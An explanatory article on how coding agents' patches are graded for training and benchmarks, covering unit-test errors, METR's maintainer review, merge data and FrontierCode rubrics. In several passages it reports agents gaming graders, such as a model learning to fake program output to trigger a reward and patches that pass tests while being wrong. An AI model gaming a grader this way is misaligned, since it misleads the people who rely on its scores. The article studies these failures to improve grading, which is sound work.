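The pass rate is 48%, and 12 of the 48 passing patches are bad. So even when tests catch four in five bad patches, a quarter of the patches that pass can be bad. This makes published figures easy to misread. The 26.1% that Zhang and colleagues found is a share of passing patches, and it doesn't measure the fraction of all bad patches that pass the tests.

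The share of bad patches among the passes also depends on how often the agent writes good ones. If only 10 of the 100 patches were good, the same tests would pass 9 good ones and 18 bad ones, and two-thirds of the rewards would go to bad patches. If 80 were good, only 4 of 76 passes would be bad. Zhang and colleagues found that wrong patches made up 19–36% of the passes at every level of difficulty, without the simple rise one would expect on harder tasks, where agents write fewer good patches. This suggests that the tests' error rates differ from task to task.

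In training, the average reward in the table is 0.48, so each of the 12 bad patches that pass gets an advantage of +0.52, the same as a correct one. Each of the 4 rejected good patches gets −0.48. On average, though, the signal still points the right way:

average advantage of a good patch = 0.90 − 0.48 = +0.42

average advantage of a bad patch = 0.20 − 0.48 = −0.28

The gap between them, 0.70, is the pass rate of good patches minus the pass rate of bad ones.

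### Errors that slow learning and errors that redirect it

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyzed how this gap affects training in a simplified model of GRPO, where the grader's errors are random and their probability depends only on whether an attempt is good. If the gap is positive, bad attempts gradually die out. If it's zero, training drifts, and if it's negative, bad attempts take over. A smaller positive gap slows learning but doesn't change the end result. When they trained a small model on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards, its accuracy improved when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative.

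Moderate random errors in grading can have little effect on the trained model. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs in which researchers added errors to rewards from unit tests. With 5% false positives and 5% false negatives, the best average test score was 0.892. With 30% of each, it was 0.869, although most settings had only one run. But training budgets are finite, so slower learning can also produce a worse final model. Gupta and Joshi cite results from Rad and colleagues in which the final score was 20.8 with a perfect grader. At a gap of 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

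Grading errors that depend on a feature of the attempt have a different effect, because the model can learn to produce or avoid that feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors in a grader of arithmetic answers. When the grader rejected correct answers in one format, the model stopped using that format and ended up about as accurate as with a sound grader. False positives did more damage. When the grader accepted answers that were merely close, almost every attempt earned the reward by about step 50, and the model stopped improving because there were no differences in reward left to learn from.

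In the same study, accepting any answer with the word "python" destroyed the model's accuracy, while accepting any answer with "Certainly" only held it back. A model that opens with "Certainly!" can still do the sum properly, and mostly did. The model trained on "python" learned to write something that looked like a program and then invent its output. The damage depended on how much the trigger word improved an attempt's reward and how often the model already produced it, so a grader's overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly.

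Most errors that software tests make are of this systematic kind. In one SWE-Gym task, the issue asks pandas, a data analysis library, to warn users that a certain kind of input will stop working. The issue doesn't specify the warning's wording, but the hidden test requires the project's exact sentence. Zhang and colleagues examined a group of eight training attempts, all of which added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the project's sentence, and four others failed only because their wording was different. Training on this group favored recalling the original text. In another task, the issue asks for one function to return long results in pages, but the tests also require this of a second function that the issue never mentions. Of 40 attempts, 30 failed only the second function's test, and the only attempt that earned a reward had changed both functions.

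Knowing one project's warning text won't help on the next task, so much of this may cancel out over a large training set. But training could repeatedly reward two broader habits, guessing what the original project did and doing more than the issue asks. False positives could similarly reward an agent for fixing only the example in the issue, even if it isn't looking for ways to cheat. There is little sign so far that ordinary false positives become more common during training. When Zhang and colleagues applied stricter tests to passing patches from their own training runs, the share that failed stayed at about 19% throughout. Those runs used a small model and lasted 80 steps, so they don't rule out an increase in longer training or with a more capable agent.

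### Checking tasks before training

The first large training sets, such as SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, included a task if its tests failed on the original code and passed with the reference patch. This check shows that an agent can earn the reward, but not whether the tests would reject a wrong patch or accept a correct one written differently.

Dropping tasks that the model never solves is easy and removes many faulty ones, but it keeps all the faulty tasks that affect training. Tasks that always earn zero reward provide no training signal, so the faulty tasks that matter are those the model sometimes solves. In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang and colleagues found a test that rejects correct fixes in 74% of the tasks their model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. The faulty tasks it sometimes solved supplied 19.5% of the groups that had any difference in reward.

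Developers have therefore begun to inspect the tasks themselves. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) labels tasks whose tests depend on unstated names or whose descriptions rely on outside links, so that trainers can leave them out. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes discarding tasks that run correctly but whose descriptions are vague or give away the solution. The Qwen team uses an AI agent that explores each codebase and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The agent agreed with human labels less often on whether the tests matched than on whether the instructions were clear. Training on the tasks it approved gave better results on two benchmarks and about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

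A more demanding check is to write wrong patches and see whether they pass. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project led by researchers at the data company Snowflake, did this for three public collections. Of 21,099 candidate tasks, 17,861 met the traditional standard. An AI agent then checked whether the reference patch fixes the issue, whether the tests check what the issue describes, and whether the issue states everything the tests require. For the second check, it wrote plausible wrong patches and graded them as they would be graded in training. In 5,351 tasks, a wrong patch earned the full reward. In 926 others, the reference patch itself didn't fix the issue. Only 7,500 tasks remained, including 1,233 whose issue text the agent had rewritten to include the missing requirements.

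Rewriting the task can work very well. In one task, the tests required a particular error message. After Zhang and colleagues added a sentence giving the message, their model went from succeeding in none of eight attempts to succeeding in seven. But the new text can also give away the solution. Dan and colleagues require the instructions to state any behavior the tests check without revealing how the reference patch achieves it. A second engineer, who has seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then has to solve the task from the new text. Many tasks can't meet standards like these. Of the 588 repairs that Zhang and colleagues attempted, 184 passed their checks. The requirements in repaired tasks are also more complete than those most real users give, so agents get less practice at working out what someone meant.

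Zhang and colleagues tested the benefit of auditing by training the same model on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited ones of similar difficulty, three times each. The models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Removing the never-solved tasks from the original set brought no such gain on average. Only 42 of the audited tasks had rewritten descriptions, so the result mainly reflects the removal of faulty tasks.

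The evidence on adding stricter tests is mixed. New tests can introduce false negatives. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the replacement tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected the reference patch. Zhang and colleagues kept a new test only if it accepted every passing patch that they hadn't classed as a false positive. The remaining tests covered 143 of their 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives, but training with them didn't detectably change benchmark scores.

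Liu and colleagues did find a benefit from stricter tests. They strengthened the tests for 4,889 tasks where wrong patches had passed, then trained one model with the old tests and another with the new. After 200 steps, the model trained with stricter tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified, while the other never got above 55.5% in 350 steps. All of their tasks had needed stricter tests, which may explain the larger effect, but they trained each model only once. Both studies also measured success with benchmarks whose tests accept some wrong patches, so a model that had learned to write fewer of those patches wouldn't necessarily score higher.

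## What human reviewers judge, and how far they agree

Patch B, the date fix that also reformats three unrelated files, would pass even flawless tests, but a maintainer reading it can object to the reformatting. Maintainers miss bugs too, however, and one may accept a patch that another rejects.

### What developers use review for

Developers say they review code mainly to find bugs, but most of their comments are about something else. In a study of code review at Microsoft, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) surveyed 873 programmers and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Of the programmers, 44% gave finding defects as their first reason for reviewing, and 39% gave improving the code, for example by making it more readable or consistent. Only 14% of the comments concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements. Most of the defects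 were small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and just five comments were about security.

The interviews suggest a reason. Reviewers said the hardest part of reviewing was understanding the change and why someone had made it, and programmers rated finding defects as the task that needs the most understanding. Reviewers who know the files well give deeper comments, while others tend to look for obvious mistakes. One senior developer had often seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems.

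At Google, by contrast, the main aim of review has been understandable code from the start, according to one of the company's first employees, interviewed for *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018). Review also ensured that more than one person knew each part of the codebase. Across 9 million changes, the median change had 24 modified lines and one reviewer, and over 80% needed at most one round of corrections. All 44 developers asked about a recent change considered review at Google valuable, but only 2 said the comments had found a bug. Google runs automated checks before merging, so reviewers have fewer bugs left to find.

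Approval is therefore weak evidence that a patch has no hidden faults. Review is also valuable as a way to teach developers. This is partly why Google developers in their first year get more than twice as many comments per change as their colleagues, so the number of comments would make a poor grade.

### METR's blind review of agent patches

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with human review. The first comparison, *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two large open-source repositories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, but even working code often needed changes before anyone could merge it, because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or was hard to maintain. METR's own staff reviewed the code. The tasks were large, with human solutions averaging over 500 changed lines.

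For the second study, in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two came from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 tasks. The reference patches for these tasks average about 17 changed lines. The agent patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a control, METR mixed in 47 reference patches, which the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who wrote each patch.

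The maintainers saw each patch in a private copy of the repository, restored to its state at the time. They accepted the patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. They also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. Apart from a small check, METR sent them only patches that had passed the hidden tests, and it counted patches that had failed as rejected.

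That shortcut could be unfair to agents, since hidden tests sometimes reject correct patches. In the check, maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task. This doesn't contradict the high rates of faulty tests in OpenAI's audits, because a test that could reject a correct fix doesn't change the result for an agent whose patch is wrong anyway. METR also didn't pick the 31 patches at random.

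### The 68% baseline

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference patches. If they turn down almost a third of the changes their own projects once merged, an agent can't reasonably be expected to reach 100%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline:

adjusted acceptance = acceptance rate ÷ 0.68

A model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%, meaning that maintainers accept its patches half as often as the human ones. Across the five models, the share of patches that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers accepted. After the adjustment, the gap was 24.2 points. These two gaps imply the following averages:

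| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| Adjusted | 57.6% | 33.4% | 24.2 points |

The first column stays the same because every reference patch passes the tests. Maintainers accepted about 40% of the agent patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches.

The baseline comes from 47 patches, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. The gap is therefore real, but its size is uncertain. The adjusted score compares agent patches with human patches. It would equal the share of agent patches that are good only if every rejected reference patch was good and maintainers never accepted a bad patch. If either assumption is wrong, the true share is below 33%.

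### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches didn't fix the issue or had bugs, and some broke other code. These patches were false positives of the tests, and the maintainers found the faults by reading the code. Other patches worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's standards.

The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 barely raised the acceptance rate, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on it than the Anthropic models.

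It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so chance could explain the difference. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that were the best available at release are included. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

The gap appeared in all three projects and was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each, so we can't tell from these figures whether the project or the individual maintainer was more demanding.

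### Objections to the study, and newer models

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors normally revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. Feedback does help some agent patches get merged. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* examined 364 merged agent pull requests. In 28 of them, the agent had revised its work after a reviewer's comments, and in another 28, a reviewer had added commits to complete the work. But 288 were merged without any visible revision, so a lack of feedback probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

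The review conditions were also artificial. The maintainers had no automated checks to consult and were judging old issues, which may have made them more cautious. They may have recognized some reference patches, which would have raised the baseline. But METR helped the agents by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests and by removing leftover debugging files from the patches.

Another objection concerns the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR's evaluations for leaving out Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and credits such products with much of the practical progress during 2025. The maintainer study has the same limitation, because all its patches came from Epoch AI's standard benchmark runs.

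The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR estimated its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, at about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. Both estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length. Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, considers such gaps temporary. He argues, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, that even a tenfold gap closes quickly if capabilities double every three to six months. At that rate, going from 8 minutes to 50 would take roughly 8 to 16 months. This assumes that maintainers' verdicts improve as fast as test results, which METR can't confirm from its trend data.

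Evidence on later models is less direct. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that newer models sped up software developers, whereas early-2025 models had slowed down experienced developers. METR no longer trusts the method used for this comparison, because some developers declined to take part or kept certain work out of the study, and it thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Faster work doesn't show that patches are mergeable as submitted, and neither do near-perfect test scores, such as Claude Opus 5's on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-6 Astra's results on SlopCodeBench suggest that code structure remains a weakness.

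### What else decides a merge

Commissioning patch reviews from maintainers is expensive, but public repositories already contain millions of merge decisions. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a version of AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub, that contained 2.7 million pull requests. If merges reliably indicated quality, they could be used to grade patches on this scale without extra reviews.

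The type of task affects whether maintainers accept a change, apart from the quality of the work. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that maintainers accept changes to documentation, build settings and automated checks more often than changes to what the program does. Codex had an acceptance rate of 92% on documentation, compared with an average of 83% across task types. An agent could therefore raise its merge rate just by choosing easier tasks.

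The size of a change also matters. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* found that unmerged pull requests tend to change more lines and more files. Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 agent pull requests meant to make software faster or less wasteful. The median number of changed lines was 90 in merged requests and 159 in rejected ones. Some of this difference reflects quality, but even a necessary large change takes longer to review.

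Reviewers often don't spend that time. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason in 61% of rejections, and 37% of rejected pull requests closed within a day without any human comment. Devin closes its own pull requests after a week of inactivity, so some "rejections" mean only that nobody responded. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) also lists abandonment by reviewers among the main causes of rejection.

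Approvals can be just as hasty, especially when the person who asked an agent for a change can also merge it. People in that position merged 209 of the performance fixes within an hour, and 97% of those fixes have no written human comment. The owner of an audio display library merged a 19-line Codex patch after four minutes. The patch was supposed to store the results of a calculation so that zooming wouldn't repeat it. But it never saved the copy of the audio that it needed to compare with new audio, so the program kept repeating the calculation.

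Trust in the author has a particularly large effect on acceptance. Repositories that had previously merged at most 40% of their agent pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. A repository's record with agents predicted the outcome better than any property of the patch that the researchers measured. Similarly, for human authors, Qi and colleagues cite an analysis by Tsay and colleagues of 659,501 pull requests, in which an author's earlier contact with the project and its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did.

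These influences make merge rates a poor way to compare agents. Copilot's rate was 43% in the 33,596 pull requests that *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* examined, but 68% in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026). The second paper started from the same collection but kept only closed pull requests in permissively licensed repositories, and only if someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on them. Codex had the highest acceptance rate in the task-level study, but Claude ranked first in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), which adjusts for differences between repositories.

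### Merge decisions as a reward

A merge is also weak evidence that a change does what its author claims. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged performance fixes and found that 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behavior on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Of the 23 rejected fixes they could rerun, 6 delivered the claimed improvement. Maintainers may therefore be filtering out some weak fixes, but the researchers chose and tested the two samples differently, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

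Other problems appear after merging. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that their odds of needing a verified fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same repositories. When they were merged, the pull requests that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the rest. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked merged changes for 90 days and found that agents differed more from each other than from people on several measures of quality and maintenance.

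Merge decisions are also hard to use in training, because each one applies only to the patch that someone submitted, while training produces thousands of new patches. A trainer would need a second model to predict whether maintainers would merge a patch, and that model could learn everything that influenced past decisions.

Some of these influences would cancel out because the advantage compares attempts at the same task. A repository's general distrust of agents, for example, would lower all the scores equally. Influences that vary between attempts, such as the length of the description, would remain. Among the performance fixes, the median description was 271 words for rejected pull requests and 97 for merged ones. Within each of Codex, Copilot and Devin, length made no difference. The overall gap arose because Codex writes short descriptions and has a high acceptance rate, which is largely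 due to its users often merging their own agent's work. A model trained on all the data together could still learn to favor short descriptions, and the coding agent would then learn to write them.

Merge decisions do contain some information about quality once these influences are held constant. Qi and colleagues paired merged and rejected fixes from the same agent and repository, then asked a language model which one it would merge, without telling it the outcomes. It picked the merged fix in 33 of 40 pairs, often because the other one added machinery that the problem didn't need. Deletions also made up a larger share of the changed lines in merged fixes (26%) than in rejected ones (15%). Comparisons within a repository are therefore more promising as training data than raw merge labels. But rewarding deletions directly would be risky, because an agent can delete code that the program needs.

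### How often reviewers disagree

Projects where several people score each patch provide a more direct measure of disagreement. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 49,694 reviews from OpenStack, a cloud computing project, and Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces. Depending on the community, 15–37% of the patch revisions studied had both positive and negative scores. In one Qt review, the first reviewer approved a patch and the second blocked it because its scope was too narrow. They argued for five days without agreeing, and a month later the author abandoned the patch.

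Many disagreements have nothing to do with the code. When reviewers were strongly divided and the author gave up, the cause was often release planning or someone else's parallel solution to the same problem. A negative score usually isn't final, either. Projects eventually merged 71% of the patches whose positive and negative scores were equally strong, often after revisions or a change in timing. On average, merged patches with divided scores had one or two more reviewers than those without.

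These reviewers could see each other's scores, so their verdicts weren't independent. METR's 68% compares a maintainer's current verdict with the project's original decision to merge the patch, so it doesn't measure agreement between two independent reviewers either. Standards may also have changed between the two decisions. METR divided the scikit-learn patches between its two maintainers instead of giving both the same ones.

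### Rewards from one reviewer or several

Suppose an agent writes only patches as good as the reference patches, and one maintainer grades them and accepts 68% of them. The agent can't raise its average reward above 0.68 by improving within that standard. If it makes eight equally good attempts, the maintainer has a 95% chance of accepting some and rejecting others. An accepted patch then gets an advantage of about +0.32 and a rejected one about −0.68, although neither is better. Sound tests would pass all eight, so the model would not change.

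Random rejections would mostly slow down learning, as random errors in tests do, but the agent would pick up any consistent preference. If the date library's maintainer always prefers `InvalidDate` to `DateOutOfRange`, the agent will learn to use `InvalidDate`, which is useful in this library but may be wrong in another. METR's data can't show how much of the 32% is random and how much comes from consistent preferences.

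Additional reviewers help with random errors. Suppose each reviewer accepts 68% of good patches and, to pick a figure for illustration, 10% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, a majority vote gives these results:

| Reviewers | Good patches accepted | Bad patches accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 10% | 58 points |
| 3 | 76% | 3% | 73 points |
| 5 | 81% | 1% | 80 points |

As with tests, a wider gap means a stronger training signal. Real reviewers would gain less than this because they share habits and overlook the same subtle bugs. Human review also takes a lot of time. Sadowski and colleagues found that Google developers spend an average of 3.2 hours a week on it. At that rate, the 1,700 hours needed to review one training run would fill the weekly review time of about 530 developers, and three reviewers per patch would triple that. Human verdicts are more practical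 for checking a cheaper grader on a sample of patches.

A finer scale gets more information from each review. METR's maintainers rated the reference patches at 90% progress on average, and about 85% of them at 80% or more, even though they accepted only 68%. At least half of the rejected reference patches must therefore have been close to acceptable. A yes-or-no reward treats such a patch like one that fixes nothing. With invented scores for four patches, the difference looks like this:

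| Patch | Yes-or-no reward | Advantage | Progress score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to merge | 1 | +0.75 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Works, but has a poorly named function | 0 | −0.25 | 0.85 | +0.25 |
| Fixes half the problem | 0 | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Fixes nothing | 0 | −0.25 | 0.10 | −0.50 |

The progress scores reinforce the second patch, which is sensible early in training, when most attempts are worse. As the agent improves and more attempts reach 0.95, the average rises and the same patch gets a negative advantage. A maintainer who marks everything ten points lower does no harm as long as the same person grades every attempt at a task. If different people grade the attempts, the patches the stricter person grades will look worse than they are.

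Progress scores don't remove the gap METR found between test results and maintainers' judgments. When METR counted any patch that passed the tests and had a progress score above 80% as a success, the unadjusted gap narrowed from 34.9 points to 23.8. Many of the agents' patches therefore needed more than a few small corrections before they could be merged.

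## Grading against a maintainer's written criteria

A maintainer who reviews eight attempts at one task makes the same judgments eight times, and may make them inconsistently. The maintainer can instead write the judgments down once as a list of criteria for that task, which trainers call a rubric, and have software apply it to every attempt. Most of the human effort then comes before the first attempt, and grading each patch takes little more than computer time.

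Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode grades code changes against criteria written by the project's maintainers. For the first version, in June 2026, Lu and colleagues recruited more than 20 open-source developers, who built 150 tasks from 36 repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some tasks combine a chain of pull requests, and others start from an informal request. The agent gets a description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, along with the project's general rules for testing, formatting and style. It has to infer the rest from the codebase, as an outside contributor would.

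### Blockers and weights

Under the maintainer's criteria, a patch should solve the problem, break nothing that already works, pass the project's build and style checks, include tests that capture the desired behavior, change only what it needs to, and follow the codebase's conventions and sound design. The criteria don't cover whether the change is worth making, because the maintainer decided that by setting the task.

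For each criterion, the maintainer decides whether it's a blocker, meaning that failing it would stop a merge, and how much weight it carries. Blockers can concern speed or scope as well as correctness. Non-blockers are mostly matters such as style and readability. The score then works like this:

score = 0, if the patch fails any blocker

score = weight of the criteria passed ÷ weight of all criteria, otherwise

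Here is an invented rubric for the date bug, applied to the four earlier patches and a new one, Patch E. It is the same as Patch A except that it hard-codes the length of each month instead of using the library's helper function.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests pass | 4, blocker | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Existing tests and style checks pass | 1, blocker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
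| The patch's own tests fail on the old code | 1, blocker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only the date code and its tests change | 1, blocker | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses the existing helper | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| New tests include a leap year | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **1** | **0** | **0** | **1** | **0.8** |

Patch B, which fixes the bug and reformats three other files, scores the same as Patch C, which fixes nothing. If the maintainer had made the limit on files an ordinary criterion, Patch B would score 0.9 and beat Patch E. So which criteria are blockers can matter more than all the weights.

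Published scores suggest that blockers matter most in practice too. Cognition (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 cleared every blocker in 57.6% of its attempts on the full set of 150 tasks (its pass rate) and had a score of 53.8%. If both figures come from the same runs, its passing patches scored 0.93 on average, and it lost 42.4 points to failed blockers but only 3.8 to failed non-blockers. FrontierCode therefore mainly measures whether a patch is acceptable, and does much less to distinguish between acceptable patches.

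### How the checks work

For correctness, the grader copies hidden tests into the repository, runs them and then removes them, much as in SWE-bench. For style and regressions, it runs a command, such as the project's build command, and checks that it reports success.

FrontierCode, unlike SWE-bench, grades the tests that an agent writes. It runs them on the original code, where they must fail. Lu and colleagues call this a reverse-classical check. It catches a test that would pass whether or not the bug was there, such as one that only checks that 14 February is a valid date. But some weak tests get through, so passing the check doesn't show, as they suggest, that the agent understood the problem well enough to write an effective test. Patch C's test, for example, uses only the two dates from the issue, but it fails on the old code and so passes the check. If a task adds a new function, almost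 any test that calls the function will fail on the old code because the function isn't there. And when a task is to reorganize code without changing its behavior, good tests should pass both before and after. A grader could catch more weak tests by also running each test on a few deliberately wrong patches, where it should fail.

The scope check has up to three parts. One lists files that the patch may change, must leave alone or must delete. Another limits the number of changed lines, the net growth in lines or the number of files. These two need no model and give the same result every time. In the third, a language model checks where the edits fall within a file, for instance whether they stay inside one function. A scope check would catch Patch B, which no hidden test could. But the limits may reflect the solution the maintainer had in mind, in which case an agent with a sound design that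 needs one more file would fail, even if the maintainer would have gladly merged it.

Hidden tests that depend on names have the same weakness. For example, a test for `InvalidDate` rejects Patch D. To deal with this, Lu and colleagues built mutagent, which uses a language model to read the agent's patch and edit the tests, or sometimes the program, so that they are compatible. For Patch D, the model would replace `InvalidDate` with `DateOutOfRange` in the test. The grader then runs the adapted test, so Patch D still has to reject 30 February to pass.

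This is a good use of a model, because translating a name is much easier than judging a whole patch. But the model has to identify which differences are superficial. Suppose a patch returns `None` for an impossible date instead of raising an error. That would be legitimate in some libraries, but here the issue asks for an error. If the model adapts the test to accept `None`, a wrong patch passes, which is a false positive. Lu and colleagues don't report how often mutagent makes this mistake.

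To grade conventions, readability and design, a language model scores the patch against a question the maintainer wrote, and the score must reach a set threshold. A specific question such as "Does the patch use `days_in_month`?" leaves the model less to decide than "Is this good code?", but the answer is still only as reliable as the model.

### Two patches that print the same warning

One published task comes from a C++ program for working with JSON schemas, which describe how data should be structured. The program prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent must add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that puts "warning:" in front of a message and always sends it to standard error, the output channel for problems. It must then use the function for every warning in the codebase.

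Some warnings run over several lines. With the wording shortened, the maintainer wanted them to look like this:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote something like this:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr     << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

`std::cerr` is the C++ name for standard error. `LOG_WARNING()` currently sends its text there too, so both versions print the same thing and no test of the program's output can distinguish them. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a log file, the second version will send the first line of each long warning to the file and the rest to the screen. The rubric makes this a blocker, so Opus 4.8's patch scores zero.

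There is a reasonable case for blocking the merge. The request was to handle warnings in one place, and the patch leaves half of each long warning outside it. Whoever changes the function later will probably assume that it controls every warning. Fixing the patch now takes a few minutes, while finding the stray lines after something has gone wrong could take longer.

In the patch's favor, it improves on the old code, which had no shared function. Under Google's code health standard, a reviewer could approve it and ask for a follow-up. The description also doesn't cover multi-line warnings. Calling `LOG_WARNING()` for each line would have printed "warning:" each time, so using `std::cerr` for the remaining lines was an understandable way to avoid that, though not the best one.

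Most maintainers would probably ask for the correction before merging, since it's so easy to make, so the blocker correctly marks the patch as not mergeable as submitted. But a score of zero gives a patch that needs a few minutes' work the same score as one that doesn't compile. METR's maintainers could show this difference by rating how close each patch was to being mergeable.

Whether the flaw is a blocker would matter in training. If it is, and all eight attempts at this task contain it, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them, even if some are otherwise better than others. If the flaw were a non-blocker, every attempt would lose the same points, so the model still wouldn't learn to avoid it, but other differences between the attempts would still affect their scores.

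### Testing a rubric before using it

A faulty test is relatively easy to find because each patch is either right or wrong, so a reviewer can look for patches that got the wrong verdict. Rubrics are harder to check because two correct patches can deserve different scores. Lu and colleagues argue that a reviewer therefore has to compare several patches and see whether the better ones score higher.

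In Cognition's process, the rubric's author first goes through the criteria one by one and records the reason for each. The author then tests the rubric in two ways. The first is to act as a lazy or dishonest programmer and try to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution, such as Patch C. If Patch C passes, the tests need more dates. The second is to write a valid solution that differs from the reference, such as Patch D. If Patch D fails, the rubric is too rigid. Cognition also has its agent Devin look for ways to cheat.

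The author then calibrates the rubric by writing four different solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%. If a mediocre solution and an excellent one both score 95%, the rubric lacks criteria that would separate them, or the weights are wrong. An experienced contributor then reviews the task, usually over several rounds, before a Cognition researcher does a final review. Researchers also solve a random selection of tasks themselves to see whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

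Unlike the traditional check on training tasks, this process looks directly for both kinds of error. Its main limitation is that the same person writes the criteria, the trick solutions and the calibration set. An author who missed a shortcut when writing the rubric may miss it again when attacking the rubric, which is presumably why Cognition brings in Devin. Four solutions also can't show much about the order of the many patches that fall between them.

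### How much more accurate is the grading?

Lu and colleagues describe their 81% improvement over other benchmarks in two ways. In one place, they say FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. In another, they say it produces 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks, counting false negatives as well. These are different measures, so it would be a coincidence if both had fallen by 81%.

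The only method Lu and colleagues mention for measuring grading errors is an analysis of agent trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what agents did. This method requires someone to decide which attempts were good without relying on the grader's verdict. Lu and colleagues don't explain who did this, for how many attempts, or by what standard. If the reviewers used the rubric to decide, the rubric would look accurate even if it were flawed.

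An 81% reduction is also only a relative figure, and it could mean a drop from 20% to 3.8% or from 5% to about 1%. The comparison also depends on which agents made the attempts, because weaker agents write more bad patches that a grader could accept by mistake. And SWE-Bench Pro was an easy benchmark to improve on, given how many broken tasks OpenAI's audit found in it a month later.

FrontierCode still quite likely makes fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro did in June 2026, because its authors searched for the same faults that OpenAI found. But Lu and colleagues define a false positive as a *wrong* solution that earns a reward, so the 81% concerns correctness and is not evidence that the benchmark grades style or design accurately.

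Lu and colleagues also say that maintainers would approve any pull request that satisfies the criteria, but they report no trial that tests this. Such a trial could give high-scoring and low-scoring patches to maintainers of the same projects who haven't seen the rubric and ask which ones they would merge, roughly as METR did with patches that had passed tests. There's good reason to think the rubrics record what their authors care about, but without such a trial we don't know how well they predict another maintainer's decision.

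### Versions 1.1 and 2.0

In the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores, but they depended heavily on which tasks were counted. It scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These sets are nested, so if Cognition used the same settings throughout, the model must have averaged about 87% on the easiest 50.

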